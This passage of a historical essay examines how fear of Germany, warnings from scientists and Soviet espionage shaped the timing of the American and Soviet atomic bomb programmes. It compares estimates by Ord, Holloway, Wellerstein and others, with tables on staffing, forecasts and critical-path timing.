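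Fear is a less convincing explanation for the calculation itself. Peierls had already published a paper on how to calculate a critical mass. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used that paper to reach a figure of 10 kilograms by 1941. Someone would probably have found the answer before long even if Frisch and Peierls had not feared Germany.

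### Imagining the history without the letter

In *A bomb without Einstein?*, the historian Wellerstein (2014) thinks that very little about the bomb would have changed if Einstein had never existed. Roosevelt had already heard about fission, and something like the Uranium Committee might have started anyway. If it hadn't, that might not have mattered, because by early 1941 the committee had concluded that nobody was likely to build a bomb soon. The push to build one came from the British. Wellerstein doesn't claim much precision, and he calls the question "kind of a silly" one because history is too chaotic for anyone to change a single variable and know the outcome.

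The physicist Santos (2023), in *What if Einstein had not sent the letter to Roosevelt?*, concludes the opposite. He is sure that the bomb would have appeared much later, probably still in the United States, and that Hiroshima and Nagasaki would not have been destroyed. But he dates the Manhattan Project from the day Roosevelt learned of the letter, so removing the letter removes the project almost by definition. He also says he is interested in what could have happened rather than how. To make his case, he would have to explain why the British report would not have reached Bush, or would not have convinced him.

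Wellerstein's account fits the evidence better, though it may understate the effect of a short delay. Without the committee, Bush would have had less research to build on in 1941 and might have needed a few months to organise it. The Americans dropped the first bomb on 6 August 1945, and Japan announced its surrender nine days later. If the war had ended at about the same time without the bomb, a delay of even a month would have pushed the bomb's completion into peacetime. The government would then have had less reason to hurry, and the delay might have grown. If Japan had fought on, the delay would have stayed at a month.

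Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have produced a bomb during the war without the British programme. The British corrected the American mistake about neutrons, supplied the report that changed Bush's mind and later sent scientists to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. This is compatible with Wellerstein's view that the letter hardly mattered, since the British work did not depend on it.

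Groves called British help "helpful but not vital", yet he also wrote that without "active and continuing British interest" there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima. Ord says these statements appear to contradict each other. They can be partly reconciled if Groves meant that British scientists added little to the technical work, while British enthusiasm kept the Americans going. He was better placed to judge the technical work than the effect of that enthusiasm, because he took charge a year after the MAUD report arrived.

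None of these histories removes the fear of Germany. Without it, the Frisch–Peierls memorandum would probably have come later, or at least been less urgent, and the MAUD Committee warned in 1941 that any considerable delay would put the weapon back by an equal amount. But the war would still have been a reason to build the bomb. The fear may therefore have determined whether the bomb was ready by August 1945, but nobody can reliably estimate its effect in months or years.

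### Five wartime programmes

Another way to test the effect of the warnings is to compare countries. All five major powers that Ord studies had a nuclear programme during the war, which he calls "something of a natural experiment".

| Country | Early government involvement | Wartime scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Committee in October 1939 | About 125,000 employees at its peak in 1944 | Bomb in 1945 |
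| Britain | Committee in 1940 | Decided in 1941 to build a bomb, but lacked the resources | Joined the American project |
| Germany | Secret meeting and project in April 1939 | About 1,000 people | No self-sustaining reactor |
| Soviet Union | Official programme from 1939 | About 50 people in 1943 | Bomb in 1949 |
| Japan | Moderate support in 1941 | About 100 researchers | No bomb |

German scientists alerted their government months before Einstein signed his letter. A secret meeting on fission took place on 29 April 1939, and the war office started a project immediately afterwards, but it never became a crash programme. In 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what he would need to build a bomb. Heisenberg named a sum so small that Speer decided the scientists weren't serious. Some historians think Heisenberg never worked out how little uranium-235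 a bomb needed. Others think he knew and hid it, or that he never tried very hard to find out.

The five cases show that telling a government about the bomb was not enough to get one built, and neither was knowing that a small amount of uranium would do. The British had that finding but were fighting for survival, and Soviet physicists had made a similar calculation shortly before the German invasion stopped most of their work. The comparison also weakens the case that Einstein's letter was necessary, because physicists in several countries were thinking along the same lines and others could have alerted Roosevelt.

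The comparison cannot show which of America's advantages made the difference. The United States had the British finding, enormous industry, safety from bombing and many of the world's best physicists, including refugees from Hitler. Ord reports that half of the German nuclear physicists whose work had been cited before 1933 emigrated. A lack of money alone doesn't explain the German failure, since Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project.

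Germany is also weaker evidence against the power of warnings than it first appears. German officials knew that a bomb might be possible but knew little about any rival's progress. Ord thinks they would very likely have expanded their programme in 1942 if they had known what the Americans were doing. If so, the German case is consistent with the idea that a crash programme required fear of a rival.

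The five programmes were also not independent of each other. Refugees from Germany did the calculation that started the British programme, and the British report transformed the American programme and reached Moscow. The Allies sabotaged the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water for its reactor experiments. Ord thinks signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme. Because of these connections, comparing the five programmes provides much less evidence than comparing five independent ones would, and only one of the five produced a bomb during the war.

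### A mistaken fear

Germany was not close to building the bomb the Allies feared. Gosling judges that the Germans were "little nearer" to having atomic weapons at the end of the war than at the beginning. In 1947 Einstein told Newsweek that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

Frisch, Peierls and Conant acted on what they believed, so the mistake does not reduce the effect of their fear. It also makes the fear easier to separate from other explanations, because no German breakthrough was driving the American work. The British and Americans had few chances to discover their mistake because they spied so little on the German programme before the last year of the war, which Ord finds surprising.

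The fading fear of a German bomb made little difference to the pace of the American project. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, describes the fear as already fading in 1943, when the German armies were in retreat. American investigators following the Allied armies dispelled it in 1944, the year in which the United States spent 51 per cent of all the money it put into the bomb. Groves was building the plants and the country was still fighting Japan, so the project no longer depended on fear of a German bomb.

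## What turned the Soviet bomb into a crash programme?

The British report that led Vannevar Bush to go to Roosevelt in October 1941 also reached Moscow that autumn, but nobody there acted on it. Almost four years later, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the atomic bomb the Soviet state's highest priority. By then Soviet physicists had appealed for a programme several times, and spies had sent thousands of pages of documents and told Moscow when to expect the first American test. Stalin's decision might have come from the physicists' warnings, intelligence about rivals, proof that a bomb would work, or the political shock of its use. These came at different times, so each can be tested against the decisions that followed.

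### Appeals before the invasion

Soviet physicists started work on chain reactions soon after the discovery of fission. They learned of American and German research from a 1940 New York Times article, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). But most Soviet experts thought any practical use was a long way off, Peierls wrote in his New York Review of Books review of Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb.

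A few Soviet physicists wanted to move faster. In February 1941 Viktor Maslov, a junior physicist in Kharkov, wrote to the defence commissar, Marshal Timoshenko, that uranium-235 would very probably make an explosive of unheard-of power and that the products of the explosion would be highly poisonous (Maslov 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). He and his colleagues had a method of separating uranium-235 with centrifuges, and he asked for a special uranium laboratory as soon as possible. Leading scientists in Moscow had strongly criticised the idea of a military programme, and no such programme followed.

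Maslov proposed a weapon to the government but did not mention a German or American bomb, and senior colleagues opposed him. His failure is therefore weak evidence of how the government would have treated a warning about a rival from someone more eminent. Germany invaded in June, and nearly all the uranium work stopped. Igor Kurchatov, a nuclear physicist from Leningrad, went to work on protecting ships from magnetic mines. His former student Georgii Flerov joined the army.

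### The British report in Moscow

John Cairncross, a Soviet agent with access to secret papers in London, passed on the MAUD Committee's findings in September or October 1941. Ord thinks Moscow had a summary at about the same time as the American scientists, perhaps slightly earlier. The findings led to a decision in Washington within three months.

Holloway gave the Nuclear Museum two reasons why nothing happened in Moscow. The German army was advancing on the city, and a bomb that might be ready in three years could not stop it. Lavrentii Beria, who ran the secret police and the intelligence service, also distrusted the report because the material from his agents in Britain was so good that he suspected a trap.

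It is unclear whether Stalin heard about the report before he restarted uranium research in September 1942. The physicist Sergey Builo (2018), in *Тайна «атомной тетради»* ("The Secret of the Atomic Notebook"), writes that Beria had a memorandum on the subject in March 1942 but sent it to Stalin only on 6 October. The catalogue of Russia's Presidential Library also dates the memorandum to 6 October. But *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a critical review of Holloway's book, says that Beria alerted Stalin to the British and American plans early in 1942. The reviewer may have mistaken the date of the draft for the date of delivery, or Beria may have told Stalin in person and left no record.

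Bush received the British findings openly from a friendly government and could ask American physicists to check them. Beria got them from spies he did not trust, while his country was in danger of losing the war within weeks. The same information was therefore much less useful in Moscow.

### The order of September 1942

While serving in the army, Flerov kept arguing for uranium research. Szilard had urged his colleagues to keep their work secret, and Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded from this that the Americans had a secret project. Flerov made his case to a group of physicists and then wrote to Kurchatov with pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. The Nuclear Museum records that he got no response and decided to write to Stalin, which he did in April 1942.

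There is little evidence that this letter started the bomb project, though official Soviet histories later credited it with doing so. Peierls thought it unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference, and neither he nor Builo cites a reply, marginal note or order showing that Stalin had read it.

There is better evidence that Flerov's warning reached Sergei Kaftanov, who was responsible for science under the State Defence Committee, the small group that ran the country during the war. Builo summarises a 1985 memoir in which Kaftanov wrote that Flerov's warning and a German officer's notebook had persuaded him and the physicist Abram Ioffe to propose a nuclear research centre. A Soviet raiding party had captured the notebook, which was full of formulas and diagrams, on the coast of the Sea of Azov in February 1942. One of Kaftanov's staff studied it and decided that the writer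 had realistic ideas about using atomic energy in war. Kaftanov recalled that the state planning agency opposed the proposal, but that Stalin said it had to be done.

Kaftanov was describing events of more than forty years earlier, in which he had played a creditable part. He also misremembered how the notebook was found, thinking partisans had taken it, whereas Ilya Starinov, the colonel who delivered it, described a raid by regular troops. But other evidence supports the outline of his story. Holloway says that news of German work reached Stalin by a different route from the British material, and that Ioffe drafted the order Stalin signed on 28 September. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942) lists Kaftanov and Ioffe, but not Beria, among those who received the order's full text. If the spies' reports had been behind the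 order, Beria would probably have been on that list.

Flerov's warning therefore probably helped to restart the research, through Kaftanov if not through Stalin. The notebook also helped and, like the warning, indicated that another country was already at work.

Stalin's 1942 order was modest. He told the Academy of Sciences to resume research, set up a laboratory, separate a little uranium-235 for experiments and report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. Ord cites the 1942 expansion as an example of a government spending more once it knows a bomb is feasible. The order doesn't fit that very well, because Stalin was still asking whether a bomb was possible.

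### Three years of low priority

By February 1943 the work was already late, as shown in a progress report to Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister overseeing it (*Report of Secretariat of Council of People's Commissars of USSR*, 1943, Wilson Center Digital Archive). The scientists had only a draft design for one of the two separation machines, and the factory had not yet built the other. Three ministries should have supplied materials and two lathes by November, but the Academy had never submitted the request forms.

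That month Molotov signed an order putting Kurchatov in charge. Kurchatov had seen the MAUD report late in 1942 and judged that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. But he was reluctant to take the job because he doubted a bomb could be ready in time for the war. According to Ord, only about 20 of his 50 or so staff in 1943 were scientists.

Isaak Kikoin, one of Kurchatov's deputies, however, recalled that the government already regarded uranium as "problem number one" when it chose Moscow as the site of the new laboratory. His recollection is quoted by VNIITF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Holloway places that phrase in documents from after Hiroshima, so Kikoin may have misdated it. The government would probably have supplied the lathes if uranium had been its most urgent problem.

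Kurchatov, who headed the programme and had read the stolen documents, sent his own warning on 29 September 1944. In *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (Kurchatov, 1944), he told Beria, one of the most powerful men in the country, that scientists and engineers abroad were working on uranium on a scale never before seen in the history of science. He called the Soviet position “completely unsatisfactory”. At the end of the year Beria took over the project from Molotov, and it began to move faster. The letter may have encouraged him, but Holloway describes him as always looking for more things to control.

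In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked Stalin for a modest expansion of the programme over the following year. They requested about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff. Germany had just surrendered, so the war in Europe was no longer a reason to wait. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos and a Soviet spy, had already supplied key information about the American plutonium bomb.

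Soviet agents reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb on about 10 July, with an expected force of 5,000 tons of TNT. *Stalin & the Bomb* adds that Fuchs had reported a plan to use the bomb on Japan if the test succeeded, though Holloway said in 2018 that he had seen no document showing that Moscow knew of this. Whether or not they knew of the plan, the Soviet leaders did not hurry. One intelligence officer later wrote that Beria had suspected from the beginning that the enemy was trying to lure the Soviet Union into spending huge sums on work with no future.

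### After Hiroshima

On 20 August 1945 Stalin signed a decree creating a Special Committee of nine under Beria, with Kurchatov and the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa as its only scientists. The decree also created a new directorate to run laboratories, mines and factories (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op*, 1945).

Stalin, who had asked three years earlier whether a bomb was possible, now ordered the committee to develop and produce one. It was to find uranium at home and in countries such as Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. No outside organisation could interfere in the work or ask for information about it without special permission. The munitions minister gave up his post to run the directorate. Stalin still wanted intelligence even though he now knew the bomb was real, and he told Beria to organise more spying on foreign atomic work.

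On 25 January 1946 Stalin met Kurchatov for an hour, with Molotov and Beria present. Kurchatov recorded in his *Notes on the discussion* (Kurchatov, 1946) that Stalin wanted the work done “on a Russian scale”, quickly and crudely, without looking for cheap methods. Stalin said the steam locomotive had been crude at first too. He also thought the state could afford to give several thousand people dachas and cars, although the war had killed some 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and left the west of the country in ruins.

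| Date | People | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | About 50 | Ord |
| Early 1945 | About 1,000, or fewer | Holloway's estimate, Nuclear Museum |
| May 1945 | A request for about 400 more at Kurchatov's laboratory | Nuclear Museum |
| 1950 | Up to 460,000 | CIA estimate, Carnegie Quarterly |
| 1951 | More than 600,000 | Official Soviet figures, Nuclear Museum |

These figures don't all count the same kinds of worker. About 200,000 of the people in the 1951 total were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, more than 100,000 were prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union, and over 200,000 were in construction. That leaves about 100,000 in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium. The total is also from two years after the first Soviet test of August 1949. Even without the miners and builders, though, the programme grew about a hundredfold in six years.

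### Proof that it worked, or fear of what it could do

Soviet warnings and intelligence cannot by themselves explain the timing of the August decree. Both had been present for years and had led to, at most, a research order and a gradual expansion. No new warning from a Soviet physicist is known to have prompted the decree, and spies had already delivered the main facts. The timing is much stronger evidence than usual that Hiroshima prompted the decree, because the same leaders had already known about the warnings and the intelligence and had not hurried.

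The warnings and the intelligence probably made the crash programme quicker to organise, though they did not start it. Without the order of 1942, Stalin would have had no laboratory to expand in 1945, and Kurchatov would not already have spent more than two years studying the problem.

Ord emphasises feasibility. He says one of the most important secrets of the war was that atomic bombs could be built at all. He compares a government's decision whether to fund a bomb programme to an auction in which the losers also pay. A government that spends too little gets no bomb and loses its money, so one that cannot tell whether success will take years or decades has a good reason not to bid. After Hiroshima, the Soviet leaders knew that the money would buy a weapon.

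This explanation fits Beria particularly well. An enemy could forge a scientific report far more easily than it could fake the destruction of a city. Even after the first Soviet test, Beria was distrustful enough to ask a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 whether the two explosions had looked alike. The British report had convinced Kurchatov in 1942, but he could not order the planning agency to build reactors.

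Holloway puts more weight on politics. He argues that Stalin feared the United States would use its monopoly to dictate the peace settlement, not that it would attack immediately. Stalin thought another world war might come in twenty or thirty years, which would have left plenty of time to build a bomb more cheaply. The demand for speed makes more sense if he wanted to end the monopoly before it could do much diplomatic damage.

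Both explanations point to Hiroshima, but for a brief period before the bombing only one of them, proof of feasibility, applied. At Potsdam on 24 July, eight days after the first test, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin already knew about the project and could have guessed that the test had succeeded. If proof of feasibility was enough to prompt a crash programme, he should have started one then.

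Three Soviet officials who were at Potsdam, Zhukov, Molotov and Gromyko, wrote that Stalin spoke there of speeding up the project. If they were right, the destruction of Hiroshima, which came later, mattered less than it seems. But they were writing after the event. Their accounts also describe Stalin as already worried that the Americans would use the bomb to shape the peace, so they don't show that he was reacting to proof that the bomb worked rather than to its political use. A Russian historian told Peierls that he had overheard Stalin sending an order to accelerate the work, but Peierls gave the story little weight because the man's book had many serious errors.

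Stalin's plans for the war against Japan are better evidence. After Truman's remark he left the date of the Soviet attack unchanged. After Hiroshima, by Holloway's account, he brought it forward by 48 hours, for fear that Japan would surrender before he could claim the territory his allies had promised him. He evidently learned something from the bomb's use that he had not learned from Truman's remark, perhaps how destructive the bomb was. But only two weeks passed between the remark and Hiroshima, a short time for judging what he would have done about his own bomb if the Americans had not used theirs.

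Stalin probably needed both proof and a political reason to hurry. He had known of foreign programmes since 1942 but had no proof that they would succeed. Hiroshima supplied that proof and showed that the weapon belonged to a country that was turning from an ally into a rival. The end of the war also freed workers and materials, but the small request of May 1945 suggests that peace in Europe was not enough to start a crash programme.

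### If the Americans had tested the bomb but not used it

In June 1945, American officials asked a panel of four leading physicists to find a harmless demonstration of the bomb that might persuade Japan to surrender. The panel reluctantly concluded that it could not find one. On 21 June the Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb, recommended using it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*. History would have had to change only slightly for the panel to find a suitable demonstration, or for Japan to surrender in July.

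A public demonstration would have proved to Stalin that the bomb worked and made the American monopoly just as obvious, so he would probably have started a crash programme at about the same time.

An early Japanese surrender could have made more difference, because Stalin would then have had only secret reports that the July test had worked, and Beria might have gone on doubting them. But the United States could not have hidden the bomb for long. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. In July 1946 the Americans exploded bombs over a fleet of empty ships and invited foreign observers, two of them Soviet. If a demonstration like this had been Stalin's first proof, the decree might have come about eleven months later than it did.

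That is a rough upper estimate for the start of the crash programme, and it assumes that the Americans would have held such a test on the same date. Spies or a boastful diplomat could have shortened the delay. The delay might have been longer if sunken ships had impressed Stalin less than the destruction of Hiroshima did. The effect on the first Soviet test is harder to estimate, because the country was also severely short of uranium, and the search for it became urgent only after the decree.

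### The scientists who warned of an arms race

Some Western physicists had predicted that the bomb would set off an arms race. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to agree on international control. Ord writes that Roosevelt was persuaded but Churchill rejected the idea outright. In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, argued against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed a demonstration to the world instead. They expected the race to begin in earnest by the morning after the first demonstration, whatever form it took. In July Szilard and 69 others petitioned the president to consider the danger of an arms race, but the petition never reached Truman.

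These warnings are unlikely to have sped up the Soviet bomb. The scientists gave them in secret to British and American officials, and Stalin already knew more about the project than the scientists wanted to tell him. If Western leaders had followed the advice, it could have influenced him, but probably not enough to make him give up the bomb. Holloway began his research sympathetic to Bohr's view but came to disagree with it. He thinks an open discussion at Potsdam might have left less bitterness, but that Stalin might also have taken it as a threat and would have wanted his own bomb in any case. Soviet intelligence sent the physicist Yakov Terletsky to see Bohr in November 1945. Terletsky (2020), in *Копенгагенская операция советской разведки* (“The Copenhagen Operation of Soviet Intelligence”), recalled the mission as an attempt to get secret information about the American bomb.

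Earlier Western warnings probably had a greater, though less direct, effect on Stalin. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum led to the MAUD report, which Moscow ignored when it arrived but which helped the Americans build a bomb by August 1945. If that bomb was ready in time for Hiroshima because of fear of Germany, the same fear also brought forward the Soviet crash programme. How much earlier the programme began as a result depends on when the Americans would otherwise have demonstrated a bomb, which nobody can date reliably.

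## How much time did espionage save the Soviet Union?

Stolen documents may have shortened the Soviet crash programme, but they did not start it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. According to Ord, people often estimate that spying sped up the work by one to two years. American officials were already giving figures in that range in 1950 and 1951, when they knew very little about the Soviet programme.

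### What the spies supplied

In 1940 Soviet physicists concluded that a nuclear reactor would need enriched uranium, which they could not produce. They had considered only an even mixture of uranium and a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. In March 1943 intelligence reports showed that the British and Americans were working on reactors that used natural uranium. By Ord's account, Soviet physicists then tried uneven arrangements and almost immediately found a good one, a lattice of uranium lumps inside the moderator.

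That month they also learned that a reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Extracting plutonium chemically is far easier than separating uranium-235. The American, British and German programmes had each worked this out for themselves by early 1941.

The next important secret was a flaw in plutonium. Some of its atoms split spontaneously, and the neutrons they release can start the chain reaction too early, so the bomb fizzles. The American uranium bomb fired one piece of uranium at another down a gun barrel, but this method is too slow for plutonium, so the Americans turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. Fuchs told Moscow about the flaw and the remedy. In his Nuclear Museum interview, Holloway says the flaw was completely new to Soviet physicists, who had no plutonium to test.

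Accounts differ on when the full design arrived. Ord dates Fuchs's very detailed description to October 1945, but Peierls, in The New York Review of Books, dates a detailed description to June. Yulii Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, remembered sketches arriving shortly before the American test in July. The difference of a few months matters little, because the reactor that made the bomb's plutonium did not start until June 1948.

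Some of the information that helped the Soviet project was public. Six days after Hiroshima, the American government published Smyth's history of its own project, which covered reactors and plutonium but left out implosion. The first edition included a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which waste products absorb the neutrons that keep a reactor going, but the Americans removed it from the second. Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence, noticed the deletion and realised that the problem was important. Any time this saved came from publication rather than espionage.

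### Where the estimates come from

In November 1950 Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950) reported his figure without a supporting calculation.

*Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, estimated that Fuchs and three others had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The staff argued that if the United States had known early in the war what Soviet spies had learned by the end of 1945, the American project would probably have been at least 18 months further ahead by 1951. Their estimate therefore measures how much time the secrets would have saved a country with plenty of uranium and undamaged factories.

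The estimate also covers the whole Soviet atomic programme, not just the first bomb. The staff stressed that Fuchs knew the best American method of separating uranium-235, but the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, and Holloway says the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. They also counted the physicist Bruno Pontecorvo, who had fled to the East in 1950, although they had no proof that he had spied before then. Including him made sense for judging Soviet strength in 1951, but anything he took with him when he fled came too late to speed up the 1949 test.

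The historian Richard Rhodes, whose estimate Ord cites, arrived at two years mainly by comparing two dates. Soviet physicists learned about the plutonium route from spies in March 1943, and would otherwise have learned about it in August 1945. But the programme had only a couple of tonnes of uranium in 1943, and a graphite reactor needed about 50. A reactor moderated by heavy water would have needed much less uranium, but the programme had hardly any heavy water either. Kurchatov could start designing a reactor in 1943 but could not build one, so knowing about plutonium two years early probably saved much less than two years.

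According to Carnegie Quarterly, Holloway's book gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate of when the Soviet Union would have had a bomb without espionage. That implies a saving of roughly one and a half to three years. Khariton gave a similar figure in an interview with Higgins, published in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, where he said that the stolen plans had brought the test forward "by two or three years".

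Khariton's team was already working on its own design when the American one arrived, and Soviet scientists tested a bomb of their own design in 1951. This is the closest thing to a real check on the estimates, and it suggests that without the American plans the first Soviet bomb might have come two years later than it did. But the designers spent much of the time before then on the copy, and might otherwise have finished their own bomb sooner. Their bomb was also much smaller than the American one and twice as powerful, and a cruder one might have taken less time. However, building the copy probably taught them things that made their own design easier.

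Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the two physicists on Stalin's Special Committee, doubted that copying was the best approach. In November 1945 he complained to Stalin that the American way was "very long and expensive" and that Soviet scientists should find their own. He never got to test whether his way was faster.

### The quarrel over credit

Kurchatov saw more of the stolen material than any other Soviet scientist, so he was well placed to judge its value. He wrote to the official Mikhail Pervukhin that espionage had provided "very important guidelines for our research" and had let them bypass many laborious stages of the work. However, he had good reason to sound grateful to the government that had supplied the documents, and he did not estimate how many months they had saved.

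He could not tell most of his colleagues where the ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research at seminars, and they did the research themselves. Khariton's team had sketches of the American bomb but not all the calculations, so they repeated the calculations to make sure the sketches were not disinformation. This checking used up part of the time the spies had saved, although checking an answer is usually quicker than finding one.

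Once the history became public, Russian scientists and intelligence officers argued about who deserved the credit. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, calls this a "bitter dispute" that concerned both the reputations of the two institutions and whether Russia could catch up with the West only by stealing or borrowing from it. *The Khariton version* (Khariton and Smirnov, 1993) rejects the claim that intelligence, not physicists, was responsible for the first Soviet bomb. *Dividing the glory of the fathers* (1993) presents previously unpublished information from an intelligence colonel, Vladimir Barkovski, without taking sides.

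Soviet physicists and intelligence officers sometimes gave each other credit. Khariton was angry with former KGB officers for crediting spies with the Soviet hydrogen bomb too, yet he said that espionage had saved two or three years on the atomic bomb. This gives his estimate some weight, although he was 89 and recalling events from more than 40 years earlier. In The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*, Vyacheslav Trubnikov, a senior intelligence official, insisted that physicists had done most of the work. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because he was also denying that a leading Western scientist had passed secrets to the KGB, which gave him a reason to play down the spies' achievements.

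Khariton and Trubnikov could both be right, because Soviet physicists may have done most of the work and might still have needed two more years without the stolen plans.

### The shortage of uranium

In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would find enough uranium. An American-led trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's known supply, according to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. The United States also had better ore, which was at least half uranium, while the Soviet Union often had to use ore with only 1 or 2 per cent. Soviet prospectors did not find the very large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains of East Germany until 1946.

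The first big Soviet supply of uranium came from a search of defeated Germany. Khariton and Kikoin found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Neustadt and shipped it home. Khariton later said that, according to Kurchatov, this had saved a year on the first reactor. The oxide was captured, so that year should not count as time saved by espionage.

It is also unclear whether the find brought the bomb itself forward by a year. Holloway says it saved a year on the experimental reactor, which started in December 1946. Ord refers to the first plutonium reactor, but his figure also comes from Kurchatov. The reactor that produced plutonium for the bomb started 18 months after the experimental one, and preparations for it had begun before the experimental one was running. A year's delay to the experimental reactor might therefore have held up the bomb by less than a year.

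Kurchatov's original target for the bomb was 1947. Beria had to tell Stalin that the project would miss it, and after further delays the project was two years late. Moscow had received the American design in 1945, so a lack of design secrets is unlikely to explain the delay. Gordin writes that the uranium shortage, the damaged state of heavy industry and the competing needs of civilians slowed the Soviet programme most.

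Trouble with a reactor added to the delay. Holloway says in an interview that problems with plutonium production closed the first reactor for a year. If he meant the production reactor, the stoppage was probably much shorter, because Peierls dates that reactor's start to June 1948 and the bomb test to 14 months later. A year-long stoppage would have left only two months to make the plutonium, extract it and build the bomb.

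### When stolen drawings save time

The bomb needed both a working design and enough plutonium, and different teams worked on them at the same time. Whichever was finished last was on the critical path, so a simplified formula for the date of the test is:

test date = the later of (design ready, plutonium ready) + time for assembly

Suppose the plutonium is ready in June 1949, assembly takes two months, and stolen drawings take two years off the design work. The table shows how much sooner the test happens, depending on when the designers would have finished without the drawings. The dates are illustrative.

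| Design ready without drawings | Design ready with drawings | Test without drawings | Test with drawings | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1948 | December 1946 | August 1949 | August 1949 | None |
| June 1950 | June 1948 | August 1950 | August 1949 | One year |
| June 1951 | June 1949 | August 1951 | August 1949 | Two years |

If the designers would have finished by December 1948 without the drawings, the drawings saved no time, because the designers just waited longer for the plutonium. The drawings saved the full two years only if the design would otherwise have been finished at least two years after the plutonium was ready.

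The plutonium was probably the last part of the Soviet bomb to be finished, and nobody knows when a Soviet design made without espionage would have been ready. The Americans first tested an implosion bomb just under three years after Groves's appointment in September 1942. Khariton arrived to set up the Soviet design laboratory in April 1946. At the American pace, his team would have had a design by early 1949, in time for the plutonium, and the stolen drawings would have saved no time. But Ord doubts that even the Americans could have managed implosion in time without three exceptional experts, so a Soviet team might well have been slower.

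The warning about spontaneous fission may have saved more time than the drawings did. Without it, Khariton's team might have spent a year or two on a gun design for plutonium and discovered the flaw only when they had some to test. They would probably have recognised the problem quickly, since Flerov and a colleague had discovered spontaneous fission in 1940, but they would still have started work on implosion late. A saving of about a year from the design secrets seems reasonable, though none and two years are both plausible.

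The critical path also explains why we cannot add up the separate savings. Suppose that, without any help, both the design and the plutonium would have been ready in June 1951. If stolen drawings bring the design forward by two years and captured uranium does the same for the plutonium, the bomb is ready two years earlier, not four.

| Help received | Design ready | Plutonium ready | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
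| None | June 1951 | June 1951 | August 1951 |
| Drawings only | June 1949 | June 1951 | August 1951 |
| Uranium only | June 1951 | June 1949 | August 1951 |
| Both | June 1949 | June 1949 | August 1949 |

Together, the drawings and the uranium bring the test forward by two years. Adding the time saved on each task gives four years, and adding the effect each would have had alone gives zero. So we can't add Kurchatov's year for the German uranium to two years for the spies and conclude that the Soviet Union gained three. Savings can add up when one task has to follow another, but only until some other task becomes the last to finish.

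### Why American forecasts don't settle it

American forecasters did not explicitly allow for espionage when they predicted the date of the first Soviet bomb, so their predictions might seem to show when the bomb would have arrived without spies. Most of the forecasts in the table come from Gordin, and the British one is from Steury (2005), *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb | Years after the real test |
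|---|---|---|---|
| Groves | October 1945 | In 5 to 20 years (1950–1965) | 1 to 16 |
| The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | In five years (about 1951) | About 2 |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | By January 1951 | About 1½ |
| CIA | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953 | About 4 |

If the last column measured the effect of espionage, the spies would have saved anything from one year to 16. The difference between a forecast and the real date has two parts:

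forecast − real date = (date without spies − real date) + (forecast − date without spies)

The first bracket is the time that espionage saved, and the second is the forecaster's error about everything else. To separate them, we would need to know what the date would have been without spies, which is what we were trying to find.

The CIA greatly underestimated the Soviet Union's uranium supply because its analysts relied on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the country had very little. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, East Germany, reported that the works was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. The calcium could have helped produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but the analysts trusted the surveys and judged that the Soviet programme was going badly. On 24 August 1949, five days before the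 Soviet test, they repeated their forecast of mid-1953.

As late as July 1950, six months after Fuchs confessed, the analysts still believed that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project. Correcting that mistake alone would not make their forecast a reliable estimate of when the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without spies, because the forecast also used the wrong figures for uranium.

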